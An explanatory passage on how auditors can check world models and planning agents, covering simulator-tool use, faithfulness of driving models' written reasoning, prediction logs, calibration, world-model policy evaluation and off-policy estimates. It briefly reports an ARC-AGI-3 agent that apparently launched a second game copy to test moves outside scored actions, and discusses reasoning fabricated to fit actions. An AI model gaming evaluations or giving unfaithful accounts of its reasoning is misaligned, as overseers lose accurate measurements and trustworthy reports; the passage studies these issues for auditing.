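The method infers probabilities from which of two goals an agent chooses. Suppose a door at the loading bay opens on 30% of attempts. The auditor tells the robot to try the door 100 times and to reach either of two goals: the door opens at most *k* times, or it opens more than *k* times. The robot's first action must commit it to one goal, which shows the auditor its choice. If *k* is 10, a capable robot chooses "more than 10". If *k* is 60, it chooses "at most 60". It switches when *k* is around 30, so the auditor can infer a probability of about 30% without examining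 the robot's internals. Repeating this for every action in every state recovers a complete model.

If P is the true probability of an outcome, the error of the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the greatest goal depth the agent can handle, where depth is the number of subgoals it must achieve in sequence. A failure rate of δ means that the agent's chance of success on every goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.15 for n = 21 and 0.05 for n = 201, so an agent's behaviour reveals a more accurate model when the agent can achieve deeper goals.

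The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed environment with fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A warehouse meets none of these conditions exactly. The agent must also accept arbitrary goals and be nearly as good as possible at all of them, whereas the warehouse robot has one job. Richens and colleagues proved that no such guarantee exists for agents that are good only at goals one step deep.

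Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show whether the agent runs a simulation when it acts. Training could have turned knowledge of the door into fixed habits, in which case the auditor would still recover the same 30%. The auditor can learn from the recovered model which predictions the agent's behaviour is consistent with, but not whether the agent rejected the loading bay on a particular morning because it had predicted a collision.

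### Agents that can call a simulator

Some language-model agents can decide whether to simulate. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that handle both text and images use a world model as an optional tool. At each step, an agent could try an action in the simulator or carry it out for real. The four interactive tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, navigating a house, controlling a robot arm, and Sokoban. For these tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right.

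| Model | Cases in which it used the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with simulator available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Of the nine models, six did worse on average with the simulator available, two did slightly better and one stayed the same. GPT-5 had the best results, rising from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. The usage rates imply 64 games of each kind, so these gains are about eight and five games respectively. Performance fell further when Qian and colleagues forced the models to simulate before every action.

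The researchers also tested the models on four sets of questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. GPT-5 never used the simulator and GPT-4o used it for 0.2% of questions, while the two Llama models used it for more than a third. Accuracy hardly changed for any model. A better video generator didn't help, and neither did a prompt that encouraged simulation.

Qian and colleagues sort the failures into three patterns. Agents simulated the wrong thing, often by making a vague request or testing a single guess that they wanted to confirm. In other cases they misread the result, or failed to act on it sensibly, for example by planning repeatedly without making progress. Calling the simulator more often was associated with lower success, but harder cases may also lead to more calls, so this doesn't show that the extra calls did harm. GPT-4o helped label the causes of success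 and failure, which makes the labels less reliable than the success rates. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use a simulator better. After training on only 531 successful examples, one of the smaller models called the simulator more often and improved slightly on familiar tasks.

A simulator call in the log is therefore poor evidence of why the agent acted. Llama-4-Maverick called the simulator in almost every case and performed worse with it than without it. This kind of agent is easy to test because the simulator's answer is added to the record the agent reads before its next step. The auditor can replace "the player falls into a hole" with "the player reaches safe ice" and run the agent from that point. If the agent steps forward only after the second message, the prediction determined the action.

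### Driving models that write out their reasons

*Vision-language-action models* control a robot or vehicle from camera images and an instruction. Some write a short piece of reasoning before they produce a movement. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call this reasoning *functional* if it improves performance and *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually arrives at its action, so it can be functional without being faithful.

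Their strict definition of faithfulness is a causal test. If someone overwrites "keep to the lane" with "turn right", the model should produce a right turn, even though the camera images still favour staying in the lane. The images may influence the movement only through the text. This standard is severe because a model could fail it even if its text had a real influence. A driver who brakes because of a falling cyclist, for example, also uses details of the scene that no sentence would include.

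Foutter and colleagues consider this test impractical as a training objective, so they check consistency instead. They check whether the description matches the scene, whether the justification follows from the description, whether the chosen manoeuvre follows from the justification, and whether the planned path matches both the manoeuvre and the justification. Faithful reasoning passes all five checks, but so can an explanation the model makes up to fit an action it computed another way. Passing them all is therefore little evidence that the reasoning produced the action, although failing any of them is informative.

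On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, a model trained only to imitate annotated examples passed all five checks in 27.7% of cases. Further training for accurate paths raised this to 43.4%. The researchers then added a reward from Pinocchio, a critic they had trained to detect inconsistencies, which raised it to 61.4% but made the path error about 4% higher than with training for accuracy alone. The path still didn't match the written justification in 29% of cases. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both graded these results and supplied the labels for training Pinocchio, so some of the improvement may reflect how Gemini grades. Its grades matched those of the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check.

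In another test, the researchers used Gemini to insert hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio mentioned the hazard appropriately in 12 scenes (18.2%) and changed its path appropriately in 21 (31.8%), but its reasoning and path matched in only five (7.6%). In the other 16 scenes where it changed its path appropriately, the written reasoning didn't account for the change. Alpamayo-1.5, a leading driving model, had matching reasoning and path in about three scenes (4.6%). Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about two scenes.

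This test also changes the images rather than the text. A cyclist in the image can cause both the sentence "slow down for the cyclist" and the braking, without the sentence causing the braking. To find out whether the sentence affects the braking, an auditor has to keep the image fixed and change the sentence.

### When a written prediction is evidence of the reason

A written prediction is good evidence of why a system took an action if the system wrote it before acting, if the step that picks the action receives it, and if changing its content changes the action to match. An auditor can usually check the first two conditions in the log, but testing the third requires an experiment.

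Suppose the warehouse robot writes "a forklift will block the loading bay" and takes the main aisle. The auditor keeps the camera images the same, replaces the sentence with "the loading bay will stay clear", and reruns the rest of the decision. If the robot now heads for the bay, the prediction influenced its choice. As a control, the auditor can reword the original sentence without changing its meaning, which should have no effect. If the robot takes the main aisle whatever the sentence says, it may not use the text in its decision, or the forklift in the image may have outweighed the text. Repeating the test with the bay out of the camera's view helps distinguish these cases, because the sentence is then the robot's only information about the forklift.

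Designers can also build a system so that its written plan helps decide its action. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a method for robots that write a plan before acting. The software samples several possible action sequences, simulates their results, and picks the one whose result best matches the written plan. However, the robot can only pick from the sequences it sampled.

In WebDreamer, the web-browsing agent, the language model that rates each predicted page may be basing its scores on the link's name instead of the prediction. An auditor can test this by swapping the predictions for "Electronics" and "Office Products" and running the ratings again. If the score of 0.8 moves from "Electronics" to "Office Products", it depended on the predicted page; if it doesn't move, it probably depended on the link's name.

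## Comparing predictions with what happened

By editing the robot's predictions, an auditor can show that it stayed out of the loading bay because of a simulated forklift, but this doesn't show that the prediction was right. To check that, the auditor has to start with the actions the robot took, because only those have recorded outcomes.

The robot's software predicted that the robot would spend ten seconds on the main aisle without contact and take eight more to reach the station, for a score of −18. Suppose the trip took 21 seconds, also without contact. If the robot was at its predicted position after ten seconds, the world model was accurate and the value function underestimated the time for the rest of the trip. If it was already three seconds behind by then, the world model overestimated its speed.

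Replanning complicates this comparison because the later states in the original rollout can result from actions the robot never took. To correct for this, the auditor can run the world model again from the original starting point, using the actions the robot actually took, and compare the new rollout with the recording. Repeating this over many trips shows how the error grows as the model predicts further ahead, from one second to ten.

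The auditor also needs a baseline. Most of a warehouse doesn't move within a second, so a program that repeats the current camera image would predict most pixels correctly. A useful world model has to do better, especially for forklifts and packers.

### An agent that stops when a prediction fails

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a system that makes this comparison at almost every step. The system plays ARC-AGI-3, the same games without instructions that Tycho plays. A coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, writes the rules it has inferred as a Python program and uses that program to search for a plan. It can then pass the plan to a "plan executor", which carries out each action in the real game and compares the resulting screen with the one the program predicted. The executor stops at the first difference and saves both screens.

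If a plan of twelve moves fails at the fifth, the log contains four confirmed predictions, one refuted prediction and seven untested ones. This is strong evidence for an auditor because the program's rules were fixed before the moves were made, and comparing the predictions with the results requires no judgement.

However, the record has gaps. The executor doesn't compare the predicted screen with the actual one after a move that ends the level or the game. The agent can also bypass the executor because it has direct access to the game, although it is instructed to use the executor as early as possible. An auditor should therefore check that the executor's log contains as many actions as the game counted.

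A prediction can also match what happened because the agent has already seen the result of the move. In an older version of the system, one agent appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without using up scored actions. Rodionov closed this loophole and left the affected results out of the evaluation.

The agent completed 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and eight with GPT-5.4, in one run per game. Rodionov suspects that it often settles on a wrong program too early and keeps refining it, and suggests having it choose actions that could prove the program wrong. The same habit would weaken an audit, because an agent that repeats familiar moves can make thousands of correct predictions without testing the doubtful rules.

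Exact comparison works for deterministic games on simple grids. Two camera images of a warehouse never match exactly, so the auditor has to set a tolerance, such as half a metre for a forklift's position. The auditor should set it before anyone sees the results, because almost any model passes if the tolerance is wide enough.

### How small errors add up

Suppose these checks show that the world model predicts 99% of single steps correctly. If its errors are independent, a 10-step rollout has a 90% chance of being correct throughout, and a 100-step rollout has a 37% chance.

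The *simulation lemma* gives an upper limit on a score's error, based on the errors in single steps. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh (2002) proved an early version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. A common modern version measures the error of one step by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the real and predicted probability of any event. In the earlier example, an aisle was clear 60% of the time, blocked by a pallet 30% and blocked by a packer 10%, while one model predicted 60%, 40% and 0%. The largest difference is 10 percentage points, for either the pallet or the packer, so the distance is 0.1.

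Assume that the model's rewards are exact and lie between 0 and R, and that the distance is at most ε in every state when the policy picks the action. The policy's value in the model then differs from its real value by at most

γεR / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor. To see why, consider a single wrong step. It shifts at most ε of the probability to the wrong next states, and the most this can cost is R/(1 − γ), the largest total reward anyone could still collect from there. Because the loss begins one step later, it is at most γεR/(1 − γ). The model can make an equally bad error at every later step, and adding up these discounted losses supplies the other factor of 1/(1 − γ).

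When ε = 0.01, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the error is at most 0.9 and the largest possible value is 10, so the bound is useful. Raising γ to 0.99 makes the bound almost useless, because it allows an error of up to 99 when the largest possible value is 100. MuZero's discount for Atari games is even closer to 1, at 0.997. At that discount, ε would have to be about 0.0003 to keep the error below a tenth of the largest possible value.

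The formula is pessimistic, partly because it counts later errors in rollouts that have already gone wrong. Counting only the first error in each rollout lowers the limit from 99 to about 50, which is still too large for a planner to rely on when choosing between two actions a few points apart. The formula also assumes that errors are as harmful as possible, but many are harmless. The model that never predicted packers gave exactly the right value for the aisle, −13.8, despite a distance of 0.1. A score can therefore be right even when ε is too large for the lemma to guarantee it.

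An auditor would also struggle to establish a small ε. If the world is deterministic and 300 randomly chosen steps all match their predictions, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate on such steps is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.0003 would take about 10,000 steps without a mismatch. Even then, the lemma requires accuracy in every state the policy might reach, while the sample covers only situations like those the robot has already been in. The lemma is useless for raw images, because a model that predicts one definite image and gets a single pixel wrong has the maximum distance of 1. The auditor would have to apply the lemma to a coarser description, such as which square metre of floor each object occupies.

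Another approach measures how accumulated errors affect behaviour. *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, runs a fixed policy on a task twice. In the first run, the policy sees the real environment. In the second, its actions still take effect in the real environment, but it sees only the images that the world model predicts. The result is the share of the first run's reward that the policy earns in the second, so 200 points followed by 150 gives 75%.

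This measure ignores errors that make no difference to the policy, but it works only with a competent policy, since one that acts at random would do equally well with any pictures. Reka also fixes the policy before the test because an agent trained inside a world model can learn to avoid situations in which the model is wrong. In environments that involve chance, a good model may predict a different future from the one that occurs, so the benchmark gives the model real observations at regular intervals. An auditor could run this test in a hall full of foam obstacles but not in a working warehouse, because the robot would be driving without seeing its surroundings.

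### Calibrated forecasts

A single morning can't prove the model wrong when it predicts a 20% chance that a forklift will cross the bay, but the auditor can collect all the mornings with that forecast and count how often a forklift crossed. If one crossed on about 20% of them, and the model's other forecasts also match how often the predicted events happened, the model is *calibrated*.

Calibrated forecasts can still be nearly useless. Suppose a forklift crosses a robot's shortcut on 80% of delivery mornings and 5% of other mornings, and one morning in five has a delivery. The forklift crosses on 20% of mornings overall. A model that predicts 20% every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that predicts 80% on delivery mornings and 5% on the rest. Only the second model helps the robot decide when to take the shortcut.

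The *Brier score* distinguishes the two models. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and the constant forecast scores 0.16 while the varying one scores 0.07. Checking delivery mornings separately would also show the constant forecast's error, because it predicts a 20% chance on those mornings and the event happens on 80% of them.

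Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can become calibrated in the long run, whatever the events turn out to be. This holds even if an opponent who knows the method chooses the events to make the forecasts miscalibrated, as long as the forecaster picks each forecast partly at random and the opponent can't see the random draw before choosing the event.

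One simple method shows how this is possible. The forecaster uses only whole percentages and keeps a running total for each one. After each forecast of 30%, for example, the total for 30% rises by 0.7 if the event happens and falls by 0.3 if it doesn't. A positive total means the event has happened more often than forecast, and a negative total means it has happened less often. The total for 0% can never be negative and the total for 100% can never be positive, so the totals must change sign between some pair of neighbouring percentages.

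Suppose the two percentages are 30%, with a positive total, and 31%, with a negative one. The forecaster picks one at random, favouring the one whose total is closer to zero. If the event happens, picking 30% moves its total further from zero, while picking 31% moves its total toward zero. If the event doesn't happen, the reverse is true. These effects nearly cancel on average, so no total grows fast enough to matter. Every percentage the forecaster keeps using therefore ends up accurate to within about a point, even though the method uses no information about forklifts.

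Passing a calibration test therefore doesn't necessarily show knowledge. The method depends on learning each outcome before making later forecasts, so an auditor can rule it out by freezing the world model and withholding past outcomes. These steps don't rule out the constant 20% forecast, so the auditor still needs the Brier score and the separate check of delivery mornings.

Rare events are hard to check in any of these ways. If the model correctly puts the chance of a collision at one in 10,000 trips, the auditor should expect only three collisions in 30,000 trips.

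### Tests that take place inside a world model

An operator could also use a world model to test a robot, for example by simulating a thousand deliveries and reporting that two ended in a collision. This could save much of the human work that real trials require. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the evaluation of a robot policy called OpenVLA, which took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 real trials. But the simulated result is useful only if the world model responds to the robot's actions as the real warehouse would.

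Realistic pictures are a poor guide to this. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *World-In-World*, tested how much different video generators help an agent that plans with them. The agent proposes several plans, the generator produces a video of each, and the agent picks the plan whose video looks best for the task. In one task the agent had to identify a partly hidden object, and in another it had to find the spot where a photograph was taken. The researchers tested each generator as published and after further training on recorded actions and their results:

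| Video generator | Object identified: as published | After training on actions | Spot found: as published | After training on actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | – | 35.4% | – |
| SVD (1.5 billion parameters) | 57.7% | 61.0% | 40.3% | 43.1% |
| Wan2.1 (14 billion) | 58.3% | 62.6% | 38.2% | 45.1% |
| Wan2.2 (5 billion) | 55.4% | 56.3% | 38.9% | 38.9% |
| Wan2.2 (14 billion) | 59.5% | 62.4% | 43.1% | 46.5% |

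SVD, the smallest of these generators, did better than the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 in every column. Across all the generators, scores for how attractive and sharp the images were did not reliably predict success at identifying objects. Success was more closely related to how well the predicted images matched what the agent then observed. An auditor would make the same comparison for a robot's executed actions. The navigation results come from only 144 episodes, so the improvement for Wan2.1 amounts to ten episodes.

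The generators helped much less when a robot arm had to move objects. The best one raised success from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more successes in 200 attempts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting contact between objects. A warehouse robot's most important predictions are also about contact.

Task success also depends on how the agent uses the world model. When the navigation agent chose plans by comparing each predicted image with the goal photograph, instead of using a language model to judge them, its success rate with Wan2.1 rose from 45.1% to 48.6%. Increasing the number of simulations per episode from about three to 11 raised the success rate with SVD at identifying objects from 53.4% to 61.0%. All of these tasks took place in conventional simulators, some built from scans of real buildings, so the results don't show how well the generators predict the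 physical world.

### Rankings and success rates

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, asked more directly whether results inside a world model match results outside it. Their world model generates a video of a robot arm responding to a policy's actions, and GPT-4o judges from the video whether the robot completed the task. They compared the resulting success rates with those in LIBERO, a conventional simulator that took the place of reality. They also added random noise to the policy's actions to produce behaviour unlike the training data:

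| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal policy, Spatial tasks | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Normal policy, Object tasks | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Normal policy, Goal tasks | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Normal policy, Long tasks | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Slight noise, all tasks | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Medium noise, all tasks | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Heavy noise, all tasks | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The world model underestimated the normal policy and greatly overestimated the noisy ones. Quevedo and colleagues point out that it still ranked the four groups of tasks correctly, and the three noise levels too. But its scores seem much less reliable for comparing the normal policy with the noisy ones. The normal policy's four results average 0.67 in LIBERO and 0.42 in the world model. The slightly noisy policy scored 0.50 in the world model, although it almost always failed in LIBERO. The standard error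 of that 0.50 is 0.15, so the world model's scores don't distinguish a fairly good policy from a nearly useless one.

The final version of *WorldGym*, by Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, compares policies' success rates in the world model with their success rates on real robots. It reports that the two correlate strongly and that policies of different versions, sizes and stages of training rank in the same order in both. Papernotes' summary of the paper gives the correlation as 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

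Papers on some newer systems report closer agreement. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* used its WorldArena pipeline to rank eight policies over 4,188 simulated trials, and reports a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots. *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation*, from the video-generation company Runway, reports that people who judged its simulated trials correctly identified the best and worst of eight policies and ranked the other six with only minor errors.

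Predicted success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. If three policies succeed in 40%, 60% and 80% of real trials, and the world model predicts 20%, 30% and 40%, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is half the real rate. An operator could use these predictions to pick the best policy, but an auditor couldn't use them to decide whether a robot succeeds often enough to be safe. Runway acknowledges that its study tests rankings instead of absolute success rates.

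Eight policies are also a small sample, and a few very good and very bad ones can produce a high correlation even if the model can't distinguish those in the middle. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, adds that agreement depends on which policies the researchers tested. A world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the model. The noisy policies above are a mild example, since their noise was random and not designed to exploit the model's errors.

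How well simulated results agree with real ones also depends on the version of the world model. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, changed how a model compresses images to make each latent state easier to predict from the one before. With the same training budget, this raised the correlation between simulated and real results by up to 0.45. An operator who replaces the image encoder should therefore repeat the comparison with real results, even if the new videos look the same.

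Comparing only final outcomes can also miss errors along the way. Ma and colleagues had people compare simulated episodes with real ones and rate them from 0 to 3. An episode gets 3 if both the outcome and the movements are right, and 2 if the outcome is right but the movements or physics are flawed. It gets 1 if the video is stable and convincing but the outcome is wrong, and 0 if everything is wrong. Episodes rated 1 are the most worrying for auditors, because viewers can't tell from the video alone that the outcome is wrong.

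The researchers conclude that following actions accurately over long rollouts matters more for evaluating policies than short-term visual realism. The 324,000 simulated rollouts they report are short segments. Each complete episode chains together 20 to 30 of them, so there were roughly 11,000 to 16,000 episodes. The researchers also introduce their own world model and present it as better than its competitors, but their conclusion about realism agrees with the results of World-In-World.

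### A ladder of evidence for world models

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for deciding when a result from a world model counts as evidence about safety. A model must go through five levels in order, and each requires new evidence.

At L0, *generation quality*, the videos look realistic and stay coherent. That isn't enough to conclude anything about a robot tested in the model, because the simulated warehouse might look the same whatever the robot does.

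At L1, called *action-robust*, different actions lead to suitably different videos. If the robot turns left, the simulated view turns left too. The video can still be physically wrong, for instance if the simulated robot stops in half the distance a real one needs.

L2, *envelope-declared*, is the first level at which a result can be valid. The operator declares the conditions and rollout length for which the model is reliable, and shows that the model matches reality within those limits. The model must also detect unfamiliar situations and return no result for them. One way to detect them is to train several models separately and check where their predictions differ. A model trained only on daytime recordings would have to return no result for a test at night.

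At L3, *failure-attributable*, the operator can tell whether a failure came from the robot or from the simulation. If the simulated robot hits a rack, the cause might be bad steering or a rack that the simulation added by mistake. Telling these apart requires data on real failures, which are scarce.

At L4, *verdict-transfer-validated*, the operator has shown by measurement that success in the simulation predicts success in reality within the declared limits. WorldGym's comparisons are the kind of evidence this level requires.

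Under these rules, a correlation of 0.989 doesn't place a system at L4 unless it has also passed the levels below. This requirement seems too strict for some purposes. If an operator only wants to choose between two similar policies, a direct comparison with real results is good evidence even if the operator can't explain every failure. The strict order makes more sense for safety, where the next policy may behave in ways the comparison didn't test.

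### What the driving models could do

Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two models that generate driving videos, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. They used 400 real driving scenes, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres, such as curving left or stopping. Each model received a scene and a commanded path, and a separate program used the generated video to work out what the vehicle had done.

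They measured realism mainly by the *Fréchet Video Distance*, or FVD, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real videos. It doesn't check whether a particular video follows its command. The main results were:

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| FVD variant that gives more weight to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Commanded manoeuvre followed | 33% | 54% |
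| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| End point within 3 m of the command | 8% | 28% |
| Usable horizon | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced the more realistic videos, but Epona followed commands much better. An operator who chose by FVD, a measure of video realism, would have picked the worse simulator for testing a planner. Two models are too few to show how often this happens, and they differ in design, size and training data, so the cause is unknown. The researchers claim only that a model with more realistic videos doesn't always follow commands better.

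Both models passed L1 because they followed manoeuvres more often than the 12.5% expected by chance. This is a low bar, since Vista passed despite getting two in three manoeuvres wrong. Both models were also poor at starting and stopping, which matters a great deal when testing whether a vehicle brakes for a pedestrian.

The usable horizon is the longest rollout for which the average distance from the commanded path stays within 1.8 metres, half the width of a US traffic lane. This limit allows larger errors than it seems to, because the distance is averaged over the whole path and over all 400 scenes. The average grew roughly in proportion to time, reaching about 1.7 metres at each model's limit. If the error started near zero, the vehicle's position at the end of the rollout would be off by about twice that, or 3.4 metres, which is almost a full lane. In Tempe, Uber's software detected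 the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, so neither model could reliably simulate the whole encounter even by this lenient measure.

On real videos, the program that recovers the vehicle's path was off by 0.77 metres on average, so the measurements contain some error. The researchers generated Epona's videos themselves but used existing ones for Vista, so the two models received their commands in slightly different ways.

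The researchers left much of the ladder untested. The horizon is only one part of L2, and they measured it against the commanded path instead of real vehicle movements. They did not test whether either model recognises unfamiliar situations, and they collected no evidence for L3 or L4. They measured only the simulated vehicle's path, so the results don't show whether other cars and pedestrians in the videos respond plausibly. The researchers say they have yet to establish whether the five levels are sufficient and in the right order.

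### How engineers validate conventional simulators

A conventional driving simulator has separate, hand-written parts, such as a model of the tyres, a model of each sensor and a script for the other traffic. The established way to decide whether to trust such a simulator is *verification, validation and accreditation*. Verification checks that the program carries out its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with reality. Accreditation is a decision by someone responsible that the simulator is good enough for a stated purpose. A simulator might be acceptable for estimating delivery times but not collisions.

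A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour. Engineers can measure the actual stopping distance on a track, run the same test in the simulator, and report the difference. Thatcham Research's track tests played a similar role for Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash.

Safety standards also require a statement of where a system is supposed to work. For a conventional driving system, engineers write this down as part of the design, for example "dry motorways in daylight". Oefinger and colleagues point out that the limits of a learned world model depend on its training data rather than on a design decision, so the operator has to discover them by statistical tests.

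The researchers also argue that the gap between a generative world model and reality is "immeasurable", because the model generates futures for which no recording exists. This claim is too strong, because an auditor can compare the simulation with a recording when someone has carried out the action. Ma and colleagues did this by having people rate simulated episodes against real ones. For other actions, there is no recording to check a conventional simulator against either.

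More importantly, engineers have less reason to trust a learned model's predictions beyond the recordings. They expect a well-tested braking equation to hold at a speed they haven't tried, because the physics is the same. A learned model has no separate braking equation to test, and its accuracy at 50 kilometres per hour is weak evidence of its accuracy at 70.

An auditor can still borrow some of the engineers' methods, using known physics in place of missing recordings. With the same braking force, stopping distances from 30, 50 and 70 kilometres per hour should be about 4, 12 and 24 metres. The auditor can check this without driving a real car by commanding full braking at each speed in the world model and measuring how far the simulated vehicle travels. A model that gives 12 metres at all three speeds fails the test.

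No such equation predicts what a packer or a forklift driver will do next, and conventional simulators have a similar weakness in predicting people. In Volvo's simulation, the engineers assumed that the pedestrian would walk in a straight line at a constant speed, and brake testing could not show whether a real pedestrian would do the same.

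## Scores of actions never taken

Measuring stopping distances in the simulation can show that a world model doesn't account for physics, but not what would have happened in the loading bay that morning. The robot took the main aisle because its score of −18 was higher than the loading bay's −115. Any explanation of the choice depends on both scores, but the log contains a real result only for the main aisle.

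On any given morning, the robot would get one result on the main aisle and another in the loading bay. The effect of the choice is the difference between the two, but nobody can observe both. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). If the robot takes the aisle, sending it through the bay the next day doesn't supply the missing result, because the forklift and the packers will be somewhere else.

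Holland described two ways around the problem, both of which need assumptions. Scientists can find two very similar cases and use the result of one in place of the missing result of the other. Engineers do this when they reset a simulator to an earlier state. Scientists can also estimate an average effect over many cases instead of the effect in a single case.

### Estimating an average from the log

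*Importance weighting* is the standard way to estimate such an average from recorded decisions. It uses the results of an action on the occasions when the system did take it, and gives more weight to results from situations in which the system rarely took it. For N recorded decisions, the estimate is

(1/N) × (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N r_N), where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the situation, aᵢ the action and rᵢ the result. The *behaviour policy* μ is the way of acting that produced the data, and μ(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that it picked that action in that situation. The policy π is the way of acting that the auditor wants to evaluate. If π is "always take the loading bay", every trip through the bay has weight 1/μ(aᵢ | xᵢ) and every other trip has weight 0.

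Suppose the robot sometimes picks its route at random, and takes the bay more often when the warehouse is quiet. Its log covers 10,000 mornings:

| | Mornings | Chance of taking the bay | Trips through the bay | Collisions | Weight of each trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 5,000 | 1.8% | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| Busy | 5,000 | 0.2% | 10 | 2 | 500 |

Two of the 100 trips through the bay ended in a collision, but the simple rate of 2% is far too low because the robot mostly avoided the bay when it was dangerous. The weighted estimate for a robot that always takes the bay is 2 × 500 / 10,000, or 10%. This fits the recorded trips, since half of all mornings are busy and one in five trips through the bay on busy mornings ended in a collision.

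The auditor can compare the 10% with the average collision risk that the world model predicted for the bay on the same mornings. If the model predicted 60%, the scores for the bay were probably much too low. The comparison can't show whether the score was wrong on any particular morning, including the one on which the software gave the bay −115.

The method requires a log that records the probability of each choice and everything that influenced it. The estimate goes wrong if, for example, a supervisor sometimes redirects the robot by hand after hearing a forklift that isn't in the log. The method also requires *coverage*, which means that the behaviour policy must have had some chance of taking the action in every situation that matters. A planner that always takes the best-scoring action gives every rejected action a probability of zero, so no weighting of the logged outcomes can show what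 those actions would have led to.

Coverage can also be too thin to give a useful estimate. An action that the behaviour policy takes 1% of the time will appear about 100 times in 10,000 decisions, so the estimate is no more precise than 100 trials allow. The estimate in the table is even less precise because it is based on only ten busy trips. A third collision among them would have raised it from 10% to 15%.

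Scores of actions never taken are much harder to audit in planners, because planners score sequences. If the behaviour policy chooses each of a plan's five actions independently with a probability of 1%, it produces the whole sequence with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. A robot making one decision per second would need to run for about 300 years to be expected to produce that sequence once. If the sequence did occur, its weight would be ten billion.

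An auditor can do better by testing the world model one step at a time, since each of the five actions appears about 100 times in the log. But those examples come from situations the robot normally gets into. The plan's fifth action follows four unusual ones, so it may start from a situation unlike any in the log. The auditor could also train a second world model to cover such situations, but that would only add another prediction, not an observation of what happens.

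### MuZero's predictions for unlikely actions

In a small artificial environment, researchers can try every action from the same starting point. For MuZero, He and colleagues did this with the agents they had trained for CartPole, Lunar Lander and Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so each sequence of actions had exactly one true result.

They measured the *value prediction error*. For a sequence of h actions, it is

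| (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹r₍h₋₁₎) − (u₀ + γu₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹u₍h₋₁₎) |

where each r is a real reward and each u is the reward that MuZero's model predicted for the same step. If the real rewards are 1, 1 and 0, the predicted ones are 1, 1 and 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.997, then the error is 0.994. The measure leaves out MuZero's value function, so it tests only the part of a score that comes from simulated rewards.

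The error for a whole policy is the size of the average difference over all the sequences the policy might produce, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a policy is equally likely to produce either of two sequences, and the model scores one 3 points too high and the other 3 points too low. The error for the policy is zero, although both scores are wrong. An auditor checking individual scores needs the error for each sequence.

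He and colleagues first tested the model on MuZero's own behaviour, where it should do best because that behaviour supplied its training data. The errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily as the horizon lengthened, up to the 10 steps (5 in Breakout) that MuZero simulates during training. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced its data.

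The researchers then tested all possible sequences of eight actions in CartPole and of four in the other two environments. Each action in CartPole pushes the cart left or right, so there are 256 sequences per starting state. They ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to choose them and averaged the errors at each rank. In all three environments, less likely sequences had larger errors. The pattern seemed to become clearer as training went on, possibly because MuZero's choices became more predictable and its recent data less varied.

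No sensible agent would try many of these unlikely sequences, so errors on them may not matter. To test more interesting behaviour, He and colleagues used models saved at different points in training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In CartPole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. An early model may therefore give a poor score to a plan that the same agent will rely on after more training. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, where the researchers suspect that five steps were too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

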